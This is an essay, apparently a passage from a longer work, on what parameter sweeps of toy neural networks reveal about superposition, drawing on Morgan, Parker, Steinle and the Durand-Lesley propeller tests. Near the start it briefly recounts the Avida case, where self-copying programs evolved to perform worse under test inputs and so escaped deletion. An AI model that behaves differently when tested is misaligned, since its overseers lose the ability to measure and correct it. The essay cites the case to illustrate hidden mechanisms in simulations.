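Parke thinks that Morgan draws the line between surprise and confoundment in the wrong place. Whether a result confounds someone depends on what that person already believes, so the same study could count as an experiment for one group of researchers and as a simulation for another. Parke prefers to ask whether a surprise comes from unexpected behaviour that develops during a study or from a hidden mechanism that was there from the start. Simulations can contain both. In a program called Avida, small pieces of self-copying code compete for computing time. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they tested each new mutant separately and deleted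 any that had improved. The population kept improving anyway, because the mutants had come to perform worse when given the test inputs.

The compressed-computation network had a hidden mechanism of this kind. Its builders had written every line of the program, but another team discovered that the fixed random table was leaking each input into the other outputs. In Adam Jermyn's replication of the memorization sweep, the numbers were very different from the published ones, and neither side could identify the setting responsible. Someone could in principle trace the difference to its source, as Morgan says of models, but knowing this was little help while the difference remained unexplained.

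Morgan's question about independent action still helps to compare sweeps. Prieto and colleagues replaced the invented features with words from Wikipedia, so no experimenter had chosen how the features occurred together. These patterns of co-occurrence produced circles and clusters, whereas invented, independent features had produced polygons. Using real data reduces the researchers' control, but it allows the results to contradict their assumptions about the world.

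### Relevant similarity

Morgan also argues that experiments support stronger conclusions than models because they use the same materials as the world. Economic experiments involve real people making decisions, whereas economic models consist of equations. Toy networks fit neither description well. They are artificial and fully specified, like a model, but they consist of weights adjusted by gradient descent, as language models do.

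According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that experiments and simulations can both justify inferences about their targets by resembling them in relevant respects, whether or not they share a material. With good enough background knowledge, a simulation can be the better choice. A computer simulation of the solar system gives more accurate planetary orbits than any experiment could, although no part of the computer resembles a planet. The encyclopedia also gives the example of engineers who simulate silicon devices on computers with silicon processors, where the shared material isn't what makes the simulation informative.

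To judge whether a finding from a toy network applies to another network, we need to know what the finding depends on. The plateau at 1/2 depends on a readout that removes negative interference and on features that are about equally important, about equally frequent, and independent of each other. When Lad and Kostolansky replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, the plateaus disappeared. Those networks were also trained neural networks, so being one is not enough to produce the plateaus. If the features in a language model layer differ in frequency and tend to occur together, the layer fails at least two of the conditions for the plateau at 1/2.

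Findings that depend on the loss used in toy networks apply to language models only if their loss is similar. The toy networks' loss is the squared error of a reconstruction, while a language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The toy networks' tendency to drop some features rather than represent all of them poorly may therefore not carry over to language models. Changing the exponent in the loss was enough to reverse a similar tendency in the compressed-computation networks.

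The contrast between p and p² requires much less, because it comes from how often errors occur rather than how large they are. It holds whether the loss squares the error or raises it to the fourth power, and it can apply to any independent features whose interference the network can filter out when only one is active. This makes it one of the sweep results most likely to hold elsewhere, regardless of how realistic the two-feature network is.

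### Exploring before there is a theory

Philosophers long described experiments mainly as tests of theories. Morgan cites Ian Hacking's objection that some experiments come before any theory and are done to produce regular, noteworthy effects that someone can then try to explain.

In 1997 the historian of science Friedrich Steinle described this kind of work more fully and called it exploratory experimentation. Researchers typically turn to it when they have no theory they trust, and sometimes not even suitable concepts. They vary many conditions, separate those an effect requires from those that only modify it, and look for stable rules. They often have to invent new concepts to state these rules. Steinle's main example is André-Marie Ampère's work in 1820, soon after the discovery that an electric current moves a compass needle. Ampère placed needles in many positions around a wire. The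 direction in which a needle turned depended on its position relative to the wire and on the direction of the current. Ampère had no existing terms to describe this pattern simply, so he introduced the idea of a left and a right side of the current, as seen by an imaginary person lying along the wire.

In the 400-feature sweep, the researchers also saw the unexpected plateaus before they defined feature dimensionality. With the new measure, they could see fractions that were not visible in the average.

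Later sweeps separated necessary conditions from unnecessary ones, as Steinle describes. In Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic network, superposition requires inputs with a kurtosis above 3. Sparsity, which seemed indispensable in 2022, is only one way to meet that condition. The readout also does not have to remove negative values, since squaring works too, but not every nonlinear function works, and tanh did not.

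In other ways the sweeps are less exploratory than Ampère's work. Most vary only one or two settings, and the researchers already had a hypothesis, because Olah and colleagues had described superposition two years earlier. They also had a partial theory based on the balance between feature benefit and interference. Jermyn's sweep of weight decay and sparsity was an ordinary test between two explanations. The term "exploratory" is therefore better applied to individual sweeps than to the whole line of research.

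### Forty-eight propellers

Engineers ran parameter sweeps long before anyone trained a neural network. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of engineering, called the method parameter variation. Engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing its design parameters or operating conditions. In a 1990 book, Vincenti argued that this lets them work around the lack of a usable theory. One of the book's case studies covers propeller tests that William Durand and E. P. Lesley ran at Stanford University. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) describes the method as still in use.

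Durand and Lesley built a wind tunnel in the winter of 1916–17 and tested 48 model propellers. According to Painter, they varied the parameters defining the blades' shape, the air speed and the rotation speed. During a run they kept the wind steady, usually at about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and changed how fast the propeller turned. Their instruments recorded its thrust, the torque needed to drive it, its revolutions and the air speed.

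Durand explained in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* that the tests were meant to give designers a set of coefficients from models spread fairly regularly over the range of possible designs, and to provide figures to compare with those from full-sized propellers in flight. Designers could use the coefficients without calculating how air flows around a blade. If they knew how fast an aircraft should fly and how fast its engine turned, they could look up which shape would convert the engine's power into thrust most efficiently. They could also estimate values for shapes between those tested.

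Like the propeller tests, a phase diagram records how an outcome varies over a range of settings. But the propeller tests measured what designers wanted to improve, whereas most toy sweeps record how a network arranges its features, which matters mainly to people trying to understand the network. Researchers studying toy networks also have more theory to work with. For two features, they can calculate the whole loss surface, a calculation that nobody could have done for the air around a propeller in 1917.

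Where a partial theory exists, a sweep can help engineers judge how far to trust it. *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (Vincenti, 2001) describes how research engineers combine theory and experiment to find out how well a theory will work in design. The width sweep by Guo and colleagues can be used this way. Someone designing such a network could rely on their simplest formula to predict the effect of the number of active features, but not the effect of how much the feature values vary.

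### From the model to full size

Nobody flies with a 3-foot propeller, so the Stanford measurements were useful only if engineers could convert them to full size. The conversion depends on a single ratio:

forward speed / (turns per second × diameter)

A propeller's advance ratio is the distance the aircraft travels during one turn, measured in propeller diameters. If two propellers have the same shape and the same advance ratio, the air meets their blades at the same angles, so their efficiency should be about the same.

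One of the full-sized propellers in the later flight tests was 8 feet 2 inches across. At 100 miles per hour and about 1,540 turns per minute, its ratio is 0.7. A 3-foot model in a 30-mile-per-hour wind reaches the same ratio at about 1,260 turns per minute. When the ratios match, thrust should grow with the square of the speed and the square of the diameter, so the large propeller should pull about 82 times as hard as the model.

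In 1924 the two engineers tested the conversion with five full-sized propellers, made from the same drawings as the models and flown at 50 to 135 miles per hour. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) reports that the efficiencies were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were both 6 to 10 percent higher than predicted from the models. Efficiency compares the useful work from the thrust with the power supplied, so two errors in the same direction largely cancel. Some of the difference may have come from the flight measurements. The engineers calculated power from engine calibrations, and on the same fuel the engine produced about 3.5 percent less power after the flights than before.

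To use a toy network in this way, researchers need a similar ratio. The best candidate comes from Guo and colleagues' finding that the critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at a time. For a layer with a million features, of which 100 are active at a time, E log(n/E) is about 921. If the layer needed about a third more dimensions than this, as the toy networks did, it could represent all its features in roughly 1,200 dimensions.

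Nobody knows the number of features (n) or the number active at once (E) for a real layer, whereas Durand and Lesley could read every quantity in their ratio from an instrument. A tenfold error in E would matter much more than a tenfold error in n. With one million features and 100 active, E log(n/E) is about 920. Raising n to ten million would increase it by only 25 percent, but raising E to 1,000 would increase it to about 6,900. Researchers who want to apply the formula therefore need a good estimate of how many features are active at once more than they need a complete list of features.

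The full-sized propellers were also enlarged copies of the models, whereas a language model differs from a toy network in more than size. It has many layers, a different loss and features that depend on one another. Elhage and colleagues did find that the toy results carry over well to larger toy networks.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of language models is the closest thing to a flight test. The loss fell with width to the power 0.91, where the toy law predicted 1. This prediction was weaker than those of the propeller models, though it sounds as accurate. The propeller models predicted the thrust itself, whereas the toy law predicts only how the loss changes with width, so Liu and colleagues had to fit the size of the loss to the language models' own data.

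The memorization sweep has its own candidate for a scaling ratio, the number of times each feature occurs in the training data. But Jermyn's fit was weaker in networks with more hidden dimensions, and researchers would need to extend the rule in that direction. Nobody has proposed a way to apply the results about the polygons or the borders of the two-feature diagram to a language model.

### Four products of a sweep

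A single sweep can produce several kinds of result, and they do not need the same evidence to be useful elsewhere.

| Product | Example | What applying it to other networks requires |
|---|---|---|
| An existence proof | Ordinary training can produce superposition | Nothing more, if the claim is only that some trained networks do this |
| A dependence between settings | Sparser inputs make sharing a dimension more worthwhile | The same mechanism, without stronger influences that hide it |
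| A measure or concept | Feature dimensionality | A way to compute it, and a check that it still measures the same thing |
| A hypothesis | A language model's loss falls as 1/m | A test on language models |

An existence proof is the most secure of these, but people easily read too much into it. If one network arranged its features in a pentagon, then pentagons are possible, but they may still be unlikely in other networks.

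A calculation can correctly predict how a result depends on a parameter even when its numerical values are wrong. The calculations for two features put the boundary in different places, but in each of them rarer features favour the opposed pair. Similarly, in the propeller tests, the prediction for efficiency was more accurate than those for thrust and power.

A measure can be useful without being true or false, but it can stop measuring what researchers want, as example dimensionality apparently did with handwritten digits. In *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, Pesonen argues that simplified models can supply concepts and suggest hypotheses without being accurate. Pesonen's examples are simulations of scientific communities. In one, scientists choose between two theories, and the whole community can settle on the worse one if everyone sees the same misleading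 early results. The simulation helps researchers think about the benefits of limited communication, even if no real community works like that.

Pesonen also warns that theory and models can reinforce each other without much contact with data. Toy superposition research faces the same risk, because many groups have reused one architecture and the measures introduced with it. A researcher who expects features to divide a fixed number of dimensions among themselves will compute how they divide them, and may not ask whether a different description would fit a real network better.

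Hypotheses are the least secure product of a sweep, and the only one a researcher can propose without evidence from the networks concerned. The expectation that mixture-of-experts models use less superposition was first proposed without such evidence. A false hypothesis can still be useful. For example, the claim that a network could compute more functions than it had neurons was probably wrong about the original compressed-computation network, but the dispute led researchers to a modified network for which the claim probably holds.
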